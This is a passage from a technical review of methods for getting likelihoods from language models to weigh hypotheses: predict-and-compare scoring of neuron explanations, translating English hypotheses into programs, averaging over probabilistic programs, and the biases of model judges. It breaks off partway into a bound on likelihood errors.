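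Neither version calculates a prior, relying instead on which hypotheses the model tends to propose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Metropolis–Hastings version therefore doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. That version also takes about 15 times as long as a single run of the earlier method. They consider the approach better suited to labels and rules than to precise numbers because the model is weak at arithmetic.

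### Explanations of neurons as hypotheses

The largest application of predict-and-compare is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A neuron in a language model has an activation, a number that changes from token to token. An explanation such as "days of the week" is a hypothesis about when the activation is high.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active. In a separate step called simulation, GPT-4 received only the explanation and a new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the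 correlation between predicted and actual activations. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Simulation in this form still depends on token probabilities. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the simulator because OpenAI's public interface returned log-probabilities only for GPT-3.5.

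A correlation is not a likelihood. It stays the same if every predicted activation is ten times too small, for example. One can convert it by fitting the best scale, offset and noise level and assuming independent, normally distributed errors on N tokens. A positive correlation r then beats a constant prediction by

−(N/2) × ln(1 − r²) nats

If tokens were independent, an increase in r from 0.80 to 0.81 on ten excerpts of 64 tokens would multiply the likelihood by more than 2 million. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real evidence is much weaker. Reading the score as a likelihood requires first working out how much independent data it rests on.

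### Why high scores can hide wrong explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each explanation, and they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on only 64 per cent of the words that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered only 50 per cent of the tokens that activated the neuron. The neuron for "days of the week", for instance, did not respond to "Thursday" in one of the sentences. A combined measure of the two error rates had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes any correlation hard to detect.

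The original test used five excerpts with very high activation and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the five random ones will include one about 0.5 per cent of the time. The rule "even numbers" raised the same problem in the number game, where accepted numbers alone could not show that it was too broad.

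Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, confirmed that the fault lies in the choice of excerpts, not the correlation. They took concepts that correctly described a unit and made them too general by adding random inputs until each covered twice as many. With inputs sampled uniformly, the correlation dropped in 99.9 per cent of cases, as it should. With half the inputs taken from the most active ones, it dropped in only 60 per cent. For units whose function was known, the correlation was also worse at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones on the biased sample (0.66) than on the uniform one (0.88), where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0. Biased sampling does need fewer inputs.

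The choice of excerpts also affects how high the scores are. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) went back to 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. The published files list the five most active excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scores 0.227 without using any explanation. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the order, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data, but a score of 0.16 on such data still means little by itself.

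A better check is to give the simulator another neuron's explanation. When Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, Jev's average on the same neurons fell from 0.197 to 0.017. On ordinary text cut at random points, Jev's average fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the average for an open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019. So the simulators use the explanation, though their predictions are not very accurate.

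### How stable the scores are

More recent work mostly explains features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, re-expresses them as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that when they changed only the random draw of example texts, essentially none of the variation in simulation scores came from lasting differences between features, in either model they studied. The average score hardly changed, but the ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Rewording the explanation had much less effect than redrawing the texts.

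Chen's results are more favourable. With explanations held fixed, the scores of 49 features on one set of texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their scores on a quite different set. The two studies used different models, texts and simulators, so it isn't clear which difference explains Chen's better results. The narrower task of choosing between rival explanations of the same feature is closest to comparing hypotheses. When Chen did this separately on two halves of the same data, the best explanation differed in 25 to 31 per cent of cases, even though most features had only two or so explanations to choose from. Ten short texts per feature are evidently too few to make this choice reliably.

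Having people make the predictions instead of the model can help show whether errors come from a bad explanation or from the model's failure to apply it. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each would be active on a given passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of the 30. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had misapplied any good descriptions that scored low.

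Even an accurate explanation may describe something unimportant. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a test that takes less compute, in which a model answers yes or no about marked tokens. In many settings, features from random-weight networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe and predict. Their high scores are correct as likelihoods, but they aren't evidence that the network has learned anything.

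Some of the errors come from vague wording in the explanations. More than 30 per cent of the explanations from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". This doesn't specify whether other negative prefixes such as "un" are included, so the simulator may misinterpret it. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, since its meaning is already fixed.

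## Translating the hypothesis into a program that gives exact likelihoods

The meaning of a program is fixed, and a computer applies it without slips. Ellis makes use of this while keeping his hypotheses in English. For the number game, his method has four steps:

1. Codex, a language model trained on source code, reads the example numbers and completes a sentence that begins "The number is". Ellis collects 50 to 100 such proposals.
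2. A separate call to Codex translates each proposal into Python. The program depends only on the English sentence and not on the examples. The call uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so each sentence gets exactly one program.
3. The computer runs the program on every number from 1 to 100 and counts how many it accepts.
4. The count goes into the likelihood formula given earlier, with its allowance for noise, ε.

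Each hypothesis's weight is this likelihood multiplied by its prior. The probability that a further number belongs to the concept is the combined weight of the hypotheses whose programs accept it. If "powers of two" and "even numbers" were the only hypotheses, with equal priors and no noise, the probability that 24 belongs to the concept would be about 1 in 4,800.

Codex may propose "even numbers" twenty times and a stranger idea once. The weights should correct for these frequencies, but that requires the probability of each proposal, which GPT-4 doesn't provide. Ellis therefore removes duplicates and weights each remaining sentence by prior times likelihood. On the number game, where he could compute both, this worked about as well as the correction.

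Scoring a program avoids several problems of the earlier methods. The probabilities of the hundred numbers add up to 1, and the likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the examples or on whether a number is written "16" or "2⁴". Running the program also shows how many numbers the rule covers, which restores the size principle that is lost when a method counts errors. Each hypothesis needs to be translated only once, however much data there is.

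### Allowing for wrong labels

When the data are labels, a program without exceptions gives a mislabelled item a probability of zero. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) deals with this in a version of the game Zendo. The player builds scenes out of coloured blocks and learns whether each scene obeys a hidden rule. GPT-3.5 translates each proposed rule into a Python function that returns true or false for a scene, and two noise parameters turn its output into a probability:

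P(scene obeys the hidden rule | h) = δ if the program accepts the scene, 1 − η if it rejects it

With δ = η = 1, the rule is hard and a single mismatch refutes it. In the "fuzzy" version, δ is probably near 0.7 and η near 0.9. At those values, a positive result favours a rule that accepts the scene over one that rejects it by 7 to 1, while a negative result favours the second rule by only 3 to 1. Since the exact noise levels are unknown, the likelihood averages over them:

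P(D | h) = ∫ P(δ, η) Πₜ P(yₜ | xₜ, h, δ, η) dδ dη

where xₜ is a scene and yₜ its label. The hard version made more accurate predictions, and the fuzzy version was closer to people's answers.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a single error rate, θ, which starts at 1/100. Apart from a constant, their formula matches the one predict-and-compare uses for labels, so each disagreement counts 99 to 1 against the hypothesis. They give the same formula for the number game, where it again omits the size principle, even though the program makes the concept's size available.

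The noise model can also describe the learner instead of the data. In an experiment on rules about coloured shapes, Ellis multiplied the log-likelihood of each example by a factor that shrinks with its age, (1 + K − k)^(−β) for example k out of K. If β were 0.5, an example from nine examples back that favoured one rule over another by 19 to 1 would count as only 2.5 to 1. He fitted β and ε to people's answers. This weighting makes sense for modelling learners who forget, but the weighted likelihood is no longer P(D | h), and the fitted ε doesn't measure how often the data are wrong.

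### Revising the hypotheses as data arrive

A pool of hypotheses proposed after one observation may contain none that fits the next seven, so the Zendo method keeps a weighted set and revises it after each observation. It prompts a language model to make small changes to the hypotheses with the lowest likelihood, for instance from "There must be a green block" to "There are two green blocks", and leaves the best ones unchanged. It then runs each hypothesis's program on everything observed so far, recomputes the weights and resamples, as in the sequential Monte Carlo method of Zhang and colleagues.

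Correct weights again require the probability of proposing each hypothesis. The Zendo method makes this probability easy to calculate by running the language model at temperature zero, where it should return the same revisions for the same input, and drawing uniformly from those revisions. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* includes a proof that the new weights are right on average if the old ones are. The proof takes the likelihood as given, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating a hypothesis into a program.

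### Exact for the program, not for the prose

The likelihood is exact for the program. For the sentence, one has to average over interpretations, as before, and each program c that might express it is one interpretation:

P(D | h) = Σ_c P(c | h) × P(D | c)

P(c | h) is the probability that the sentence h means what the program c computes. Two of the earlier readings of "numbers around 30" give different likelihoods for the single observation 24. If the program accepts numbers within 5 of 30, the likelihood is 0. If it accepts numbers within 10, there are 21 candidates and the likelihood is 1/21. If the two readings are equally probable, the likelihood under the sentence is the average of these two values, 1/42.

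Greedy decoding replaces the sum with a single term, so the answer is either 0 or 1/21, depending on which program the model outputs. That choice can decide which of two hypotheses scores higher. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use the sequence 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, which "multiples of three" fits with one exception. With their formula and θ = 1/100, "numbers around 30" beats "multiples of three" by 99 to 1 if it is translated as "within 10". If it is translated as "within 5", four of the seven numbers are exceptions, and it loses by about 970,000 to 1.

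With several observations, we have to average the probability of the whole dataset, as we did for the unknown width. After observing 30, 31 and 33, the narrow reading is about seven times as probable as the wide one, and the probability that the next number is 24 falls from 1/42 to about 1/167.

A theory's likelihood should be averaged over its translations, rather than taken from the one that fits best. If someone samples 1,024 programs for one theory and reports the likelihood of the best, the result can be up to 1,024 times too high, which is an error of 6.9 nats in the log-likelihood. This error most benefits a vague theory with many different translations, although its vagueness should have lowered its likelihood.

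### Averaging over many programs

The Large Language Bayes method of Domke computes such an average for probabilistic programs, which contain random quantities and define a probability for the data. If t is the user's informal text, m a program, x the data and z the quantity to predict, the formula is

P(z | x, t) = Σₘ P(m | x, t) × P(z | x, m), where P(m | x, t) ∝ P(m | t) × P(x | m)

P(m | t) is the probability that the language model writes program m for text t. Domke can't compute it, but he can sample from it. He has Llama-3.3-70B write programs in Stan, a language for statistical models, and weights each program by P(x | m) alone, because programs with higher P(m | t) already appear more often in the sample.

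He uses the weights to make predictions from one text, but one could also use them to compare two theories. The plain average of P(x | m) over the sampled programs estimates P(x | t), the sum over translations given above. Dividing one theory's average by the other's would estimate the likelihood ratio between the two texts.

Most of these programs have unknown parameters, so P(x | m) is an average over their possible values, called the marginal likelihood. One of Domke's problems has 14 heads in 20 coin flips. A program in which every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand gives this result 1.3 times the probability that a fair-coin program does. Using only the best-fitting chance, 0.7, would raise the ratio to 5.2. The marginal likelihood is lower because the flexible program also spreads probability over many results that didn't occur.

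Domke's hardest problem was to estimate how the density of gold varies along a rod, using yes-or-no tests at different positions. The text left out the data types, and of 16,384 programs, only 192 ran successfully on a dataset of 30 tests and 71 on a dataset of 150. Almost all the weight went to three programs on the smaller dataset and to one on the larger. With 150 tests, the weighted result was clearly better than a "flat" average, which gives every working program the same weight. In the rain problem described earlier, the flat average gave a 57 per cent chance of rain and the weighted average gave 79 per cent. Weighting had no obvious benefit on two other problems, opinion polls and city temperatures.

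When one program should carry all the weight, the result depends on whether it is sampled. If it appears once in 1,000 draws on average, a run of 1,024 draws will miss it 36 per cent of the time. Domke shows that the number of draws needed for a given accuracy grows with the mismatch between the programs the model tends to write and those the data favour. Programs that fail to run also drop out of the average. If programs for complicated readings of a text crash more often, the average will lean toward simple readings.

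The likelihood of each program is only approximate here, because Domke uses a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The gap between the bound and the true value may be larger for some programs than for others. A gap that is the same for every program cancels, but differences between gaps distort the weights. Stan also does not rescale distributions that a program cuts off, such as a normal distribution restricted to positive values. Each standard half-normal distribution halves the program's likelihood, so a program with five of them gets a weight 32 times too low.

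### Searching for scientific models

Some researchers skip the English hypothesis and search over programs directly. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) had a language model alternate between proposing probabilistic programs and criticizing them, so they didn't have to define a language of models or design a search procedure by hand.

Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, treat such a search as sampling from a posterior over programs. Their algorithm, ModelSMC, keeps a population of scientific simulators, which can run to hundreds of lines of code. In each round it resamples them by weight if a few hold most of it, copies some unchanged and has a language model rewrite the others. The rewriting model sees a program's recent ancestors and comments on how well they did. The weight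 is the marginal likelihood:

w(m) ∝ Πⱼ ∫ P(θ) × P(xⱼ | m, θ, sⱼ) dθ

where xⱼ is an observation, sⱼ the conditions under which it occurred and θ the simulator's unknown parameters. A simulator can produce data without giving their probability, so Wahl and colleagues run it many times (5,000 by default on one task) and let a pretrained neural network estimate the probability from the results.

The integral is inside the product, so each observation gets its own parameter values. This is reasonable if, for example, each recording comes from a different cell. If the observations share parameters, it is the same mistake as scoring "numbers around 30" one number at a time.

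The table gives the median log marginal likelihood of the best program over ten runs (higher is better). The values for the epidemic are positive because the data are continuous, and a probability density can exceed 1. FunSearch+ is an evolutionary search that optimizes the parameters instead of averaging over them. The last column is a version of ModelSMC that keeps one program and always continues from the latest revision.

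| Task | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC | ModelSMC with one program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated epidemic | 48,794 | 45,835 | 57,028 |
| Electrical activity of a neuron | −254.6 | −256.0 | −243.3 |
| Hormone regulation in the kidney | not run | −42.9 | −36.5 |

Wahl and colleagues describe the results as comparable, but the one-program version has the best median on all three tasks. When they replaced the likelihood with squared error on the neuron task, the median fell from −256.0 to −264.7, but over five runs the interval for squared error (−341.8 to −250.9) contained the interval for the default. These results don't show that weighting a population by likelihood finds better programs.

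The likelihood does let researchers compare mechanisms. On the kidney task, Wahl and colleagues replaced the hormone mechanism in an existing simulator with a constant and used ModelSMC to search for the missing mechanism. The data covered four diets, with measurements at five times for each. In every run, most of the weight went to a narrow family of feedback mechanisms close to the original. But the original simulator was published in 2022, so the language model may have seen it in training. Domke invented new problems and datasets to avoid this.

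Wahl and colleagues prove that ModelSMC converges to the posterior if the likelihoods are exact and the proposals match the prior. In practice, the likelihoods are estimates, and the data influence the proposals as well as the weights, through the comments on earlier programs. They therefore call the theorem a proof of concept.

Translation errors can still occur when someone uses ModelSMC to find which theory has the most support, even though it has no English sentence to misinterpret. For the neuron task, Wahl and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,445 programs into 11 types according to the ion channels they added, then compared the weights of the types. If the language model puts a program in the wrong type, the program's weight counts toward a theory it doesn't implement.

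### When the translation is wrong

Averaging over translations handles ambiguity correctly, but it doesn't help when the model writes a program that the sentence rules out, because that program should have a weight of zero.

The model may correct the hypothesis when translating it. Suppose the hypothesis is "prime numbers, including 1". 1 is not usually considered prime, so a program that uses a standard primality test will leave it out. If 1 then appears in the data, the program gives it a likelihood of 0, though the hypothesis as written gives it 1/26. A correction can also help a theory by giving it credit for predictions it didn't make.

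A translation can also narrow the hypothesis. "Numbers with a 3 in them" covers 19 numbers up to 100, but a program that checks only the last digit accepts just 10 of them. If the data are 3, 23, 43 and 83, the narrowing multiplies the likelihood by about 13. If the data include 31, it reduces the likelihood to zero.

A probabilistic program needs a distribution for every unknown quantity, so a translation has to add assumptions that the hypothesis doesn't state. Many of the rain programs, for example, added the assumption that the days are independent. Additions are harder to detect when the same model writes both the sentence and the code. In the 2026 method of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, each hypothesis consists of an English description and a Python implementation. For number concepts, the prior falls by a factor of e for each word of the description, while the likelihood depends only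 on the code. If the description is "multiples of three" but the code also accepts 31, the likelihood of the seven numbers above rises 99-fold and the prior doesn't change. Adding "or 31" to the description would have lowered the prior by a factor of 7.4.

Ellis's translator never sees the data, so it can't tailor a program to them. He also found that replacing Codex with LLaMA2 70B, an open and presumably weaker model, as the translator did not make the results worse. This suggests that simple number concepts are easy to translate, although both models could make the same mistakes. In Domke's tests, the share of programs that ran ranged from 0.4 to 96.6 per cent, but this is a poor measure of accuracy because a program can run and still misrepresent the text.

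The noise parameter can hide translation errors. A program that mishandles one case in 100 looks the same as a correct program applied to data with a few wrong labels, so the fitted value of ε or θ reflects both translation errors and label noise. One check that takes little compute is to sample several translations of each sentence and compare the sets of numbers they accept. This exposes ambiguity and occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that every translation shares.

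### Hypotheses that resist coding

Python can express far more than earlier specialized languages. "The majority of blocks is red" was impossible to state in an earlier formal language made for Zendo, but it takes one line of Python. The data must also be in a form that a program can read. For Zendo, this meant replacing the position of each block with a short list of attributes: colour, size, orientation, whether it rests on the ground and which blocks it touches. These were enough to test the ten rules in the main experiment, but would not have been enough to test a rule about the exact distance between two blocks.

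Everyday concepts are harder to translate into programs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues give "chair" and "dog walking" as examples of concepts that people use easily but can hardly formalize. They argue that English suits the prior and code suits the likelihood, but their own shopping assistant, mentioned earlier, is an exception. It updates the probability of each product exactly by Bayes' rule, but it has to get the likelihood of the customer's answers from a language model.

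## Asking a model to judge how well a hypothesis fits

A language model can judge how well data fit a hypothesis that nobody can write as a program. It takes the hypothesis and the data as input and returns a yes or no, a probability or a rating. Whether this answer can serve as a likelihood depends on the question put to the model.

### Four questions for a judge

Suppose the hypotheses are again "powers of two" and "even numbers", and the data are 16, 8, 2 and 64.

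One can ask the model whether each number satisfies the rule. The correct answer is yes all four times for both hypotheses, so they tie, as they did under predict-and-compare, even though the likelihood ratio is about 4,800. These answers measure consistency rather than likelihood. To get a likelihood, one also has to ask about the numbers that didn't appear. Across the numbers from 1 to 100, the model should answer yes 6 times for one hypothesis and 50 times for the other, which gives the probabilities of 1/6 and 1/50 for each draw.

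One can also ask the model how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true, which is the right question. The answers are likelihoods if the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1 under each hypothesis. This is easy to arrange when there are only two possible observations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for 20 Questions, where each hypothesis is an entity the other player may have in mind. The model assumes it has chosen a given entity and answers a question with "Yes" or "No". The likelihood comes from the token probabilities of the two words or, for reasoning models, from probabilities the model writes out. The method drops any entity that gives an observed answer a probability of 0.2 or less. This is harsh at the cutoff, since an answer with a probability of exactly 0.2 counts at most 5 to 1 against an entity.

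A model is unlikely to produce the correct probabilities for the four numbers without doing the calculation. *BASIL* (2025) has models estimate the probability of some evidence if X is true and if X is false. The second probability is hard to estimate because a negation such as "the rule is not powers of two" covers every other rule, so its likelihood is an average over all of them, weighted by their priors.

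A third option is to ask the model how typical the data would look if the hypothesis were true. Dividing each rating by the total for all possible data turns the ratings into likelihoods. Suppose the model gives 10 to every number that obeys the rule and 0 to the rest. The number 16 gets 10 under both hypotheses, but the totals are 60 and 500, so the likelihoods are again 1/6 and 1/50.

Finally, one can ask the model to rate the hypothesis overall. The rating usually includes how plausible the hypothesis was before the evidence. If the rating is a proper posterior probability, dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio, but this requires knowing the model's prior. If the model also rates clear or useful hypotheses higher, dividing by the prior won't remove that effect.

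### Typicality ratings in a forecasting system

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested typicality ratings on real questions. His forecasting agent searches the web for evidence on yes-or-no questions, and after each search a language model revises a probability and a written summary of the evidence. For comparison, he replaced this revision with Bayes' rule. The hypotheses are the two outcomes, and the data are the search results. Gemini 3 Flash is told to assume that one outcome is true and to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would be. A separate call does the same for the other outcome. The ratings r then give

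λ = ln[(r(yes) + 0.5) / (r(no) + 0.5)]

and the log-odds of "yes" change by α × λ, where α is a factor that weakens the evidence. If the ratings are 8 and 3 and α is 1, the evidence counts 2.4 to 1 for "yes".

Murphy calls the ratings surrogates and states that they are not normalized likelihoods. The formula treats them as proportional to probabilities, but nothing in the prompt ensures that they are. A one-point difference produces a ratio of 1.1 to 1 between ratings of 10 and 9, but 3 to 1 between ratings of 1 and 0. The rating of a single search result can favor one hypothesis over another by at most 21 to 1, so a single rating of all four numbers in the number game could not express a ratio of 4,800 to 1.

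The calls are separate because a likelihood shouldn't depend on which rivals are in the prompt. A model given both outcomes in one prompt tends to split probability between them, which mixes its priors into the likelihoods. When Murphy asked for the log-likelihood ratio in a single call, the answers were inflated, often had the wrong sign and always led to worse forecasts. The drawback of separate calls is that nothing keeps the two ratings on the same scale.

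He compared the methods on 80 questions, using the same search results for each. He scored them with the Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 0.5. The starting probabilities (a market price or 0.5) scored 63.1, the best of eight versions of the Bayesian update scored 65.7, and the model's own revisions scored 70.4. In the best Bayesian version, the judge rated short summaries of the search results and took earlier evidence into account. When the judge instead read the full text of all earlier searches, the best α was 0, which means ignoring the evidence.

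In the best version, α was 0.35, so even the strongest rating counted only 2.9 to 1. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting a separate Bayesian controller around language models, uses the same kind of factor. The factor corrects for search results that repeat each other, but it also limits the effect of noisy ratings, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, so 65.7 is probably a little optimistic.

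Typicality also differs from probability in principle. If the rule is "even numbers", the draws 16, 8, 2, 64 and 52, 14, 90, 38 are equally probable, but the first list looks less typical. A judge who rates it lower is probably thinking of the rival rule, "powers of two". "Fever and a rash" may look more typical of measles than "fever" alone, but it can't be more probable. Treating it as more probable is the conjunction fallacy. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 committed this fallacy about as often as people do.

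### Yes-or-no verifiers for differences between texts

Asking about one item at a time is easier for a judge, and researchers have used this most to describe how two collections of texts differ. In the system of Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, GPT-3 reads five texts from each collection and proposes descriptions such as "is more positive". A second model, the verifier, tests each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. For each pair, it answers whether A is more positive than B, and then answers again with the texts swapped:

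score = ½ × (V(A, B) − V(B, A) + 1)

where V is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A verifier that always answers yes scores one half, the same as guessing, so a constant preference for one position cancels out.

The test used 54 pairs of collections of texts that people had already described. Without a verifier, one of the system's top five descriptions came close to a human one in 7 per cent of cases. Adding the verifier raised this to 31 per cent, fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61 per cent, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76 per cent. Even with the human descriptions, the verifier's accuracy at telling the collections apart was well below 100 per cent. This may be partly because the descriptions don't necessarily separate the texts perfectly.

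*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a verifier to judge whether each text satisfies a description. The description's score is the share of texts that satisfy it in one collection minus the share in the other. On artificial problems with known answers, where GPT-4 proposed the descriptions, picking the highest-scoring one instead of a random one raised accuracy from 8 to 27 per cent. On real texts, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores from human raters but were too large. For example, reviews of a low-price airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of its parent company, by 38 percentage points by the verifier's judgments and 16 by people's. Across the five examples discussed in most detail, the average difference was 25 points for the verifier and 11 for people.

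Some of this exaggeration may come from selecting descriptions with high scores. It matters more for a likelihood than for a ranking, because the log-likelihood ratio for "the collections differ" against "they don't" grows roughly with the square of the gap. Overstating the gap by a factor of two therefore makes the log-likelihood ratio about four times too large.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, turn the yes-or-no answers into a normalized likelihood:

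P(x | h) = exp(w × [h is true of x]) / Σₓ′ exp(w × [h is true of x′])

The bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the sum runs over every text in the dataset. When the weight w is large, the probability is spread evenly over the texts that satisfy h, which is the size principle again. Zhong and colleagues add a background category that covers the whole dataset, so even texts that fit no description have a nonzero probability. On five datasets with known topics, their descriptions matched the true categories with an average score of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.27 for descriptions that a model wrote directly from samples. The method is slow because the verifier must check every text against every candidate description.

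The method also depends on accurate answers for the items that don't fit. In the number game, suppose the verifier makes no mistakes about "even numbers" but wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the 94 numbers that aren't powers of two. The count of powers of two then rises from 6 to about 10.7, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4,800 to about 480.

Recent models judge single items fairly well. *C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three people who predicted, from a written explanation, whether a feature of a language model would be active. The model's answers matched the people's 97.3 per cent of the time, though the correlation between the resulting explanation scores was only 0.74. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a model checked which features of a car a text mentioned. Over 1,301 items, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people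 was 0.64, but over only 108 items, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is better than a person.

Verifiers are also a standard filter for proposed differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares methods of finding differences by the share of each method's hypotheses that pass the verifier.

### Believable hypotheses and predictive ones

The model may also rate how believable the hypothesis is instead of how well it predicts the data. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes the medical version of this confusion, the inverse fallacy, in which someone mistakes the probability of a disease given a test result for the probability of the result given the disease.

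Murphy follows the rating procedure in *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026), which illustrates the problem with an example from hiring. A model trained on online discussions of hiring may have a prior that half of all candidates are qualified, whereas the share in real applicant pools is 5 to 10 per cent. If the model gives a candidate an 80 per cent chance of being qualified, that prior implies a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. With the correct prior, the chance is only 17 to 31 per cent. Making this correction requires knowing the model's prior, so Amin instead asks the model how probable the résumé would be for each level of candidate.

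In a test on 1,000 résumés, his system cut costs by 34 per cent compared with the best single model. He attributes 51 per cent of the savings to combining five models and 43 per cent to updating in sequence, so the result provides little evidence of how accurate the likelihoods were.

In the number game, the data are about five times more probable under the contrived rule "powers of two, except 32 or 4" than under "powers of two". If the contrived rule's prior is 100 times lower, "powers of two" should still lead by about 20 to 1. But if a model asked to judge fit reports those odds, which already include the prior, and a program then applies the prior again, the lead becomes about 2,000 to 1.

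There is some direct evidence that plausibility sways models acting as judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) asked 14 models that read text and images to accept or reject proposed answers, with or without an explanation. Plausible explanations made 12 of the 14 more likely to accept answers, and explanations that didn't match the answer made all 14 more likely to reject. GPT-5.4, for example, rejected 34 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was empty and 65 per cent when it didn't match, but its rejections of correct answers also rose, from 12 to 31 per cent.

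### Other biases of judges

Most research on model judges concerns the quality of answers, not the fit of hypotheses, but several of the known biases would carry over. A judge scores competing hypotheses against the same data, so wording that raises one hypothesis's score directly biases the likelihood ratio in its favor.

The length of an answer can also affect a judge's rating. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read images and text were swayed more by lengthening an answer without changing its meaning than by changing the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. It also found that Claude and GPT-4o penalized filler but rewarded more complete answers, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior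 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose other models' responses were had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that the judges were mostly measuring length.

Models also tend to give their own writing higher scores when they act as judges, which matters when the same model proposes and scores the hypotheses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that this is partly a bias towards any text to which the judge assigns a high probability. If so, hypotheses with more probable wording get higher scores, and the score includes a prior as well as a likelihood.

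An appeal to authority can have a similar effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests seven language-model judges for nine biases, cites earlier findings that fake references sway both models and people. Yet citing a famous scientist does not make a hypothesis predict the data any better. The paper also describes an earlier test for six biases, in which about 40 per cent of comparisons showed signs of bias. Judges show these biases even when no one is trying to exploit them, and a search for high-scoring hypotheses could make the biases worse.

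### What corrects a judge's answers

Swapping positions removes a constant preference for one position, and asking about single items reduces the influence of style. A rubric that defines each answer can reduce disagreement over vague wording. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes the testable prediction that if disagreement comes from ambiguity, a clearer codebook should increase agreement both among people and between people and models. Combining several judges reduces random variation, but as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* points out, it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

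Cases with known answers can be used to correct the estimates. In the number game, if labelled examples show that the verifier accepts 5 per cent of non-members and all members, the true share of members is (0.107 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 6 per cent, which restores the ratio of 4,800. But the correction is sensitive to the estimated error rate. An estimate of 3 per cent instead of 5 would give a ratio of about 1,600.

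Ratings can be calibrated in a similar way, by counting how often the judge gives each rating r to true and false hypotheses:

likelihood ratio for r = P(r | h is true) / P(r | h is false)

A judge's ratings can be calibrated on a set of hypotheses labelled true or false. If 30 per cent of the true hypotheses and 10 per cent of the false ones get an 8, then an 8 counts 3 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis, whatever the number was meant to represent. The rating has replaced the data as the evidence, so calibration can't recover a difference that the ratings don't reflect. If "powers of two" and "even numbers" both get a 10, they remain tied after calibration. If the judge gives high ratings to believable hypotheses, the calibrated ratio still contains part of the prior, unless the true and false hypotheses in the labelled set were equally believable beforehand.

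## How errors in the likelihood change the conclusion

Every method of getting a likelihood from a language model introduces errors, and their effect on the conclusion depends on how they combine across observations. An error of 0.1 nats changes the likelihood of a single observation by about 10 per cent, which rarely matters, but the same error on each of 50 observations can reverse the conclusion.

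### A limit on the damage

Suppose that every estimated log-likelihood is within e nats of the true one, and write P̂ for the estimates. Then, for every hypothesis h:

1. exp(−e) × P(D | h) ≤ P̂(D | h) ≤ exp(e) × P(D | h), by assumption.
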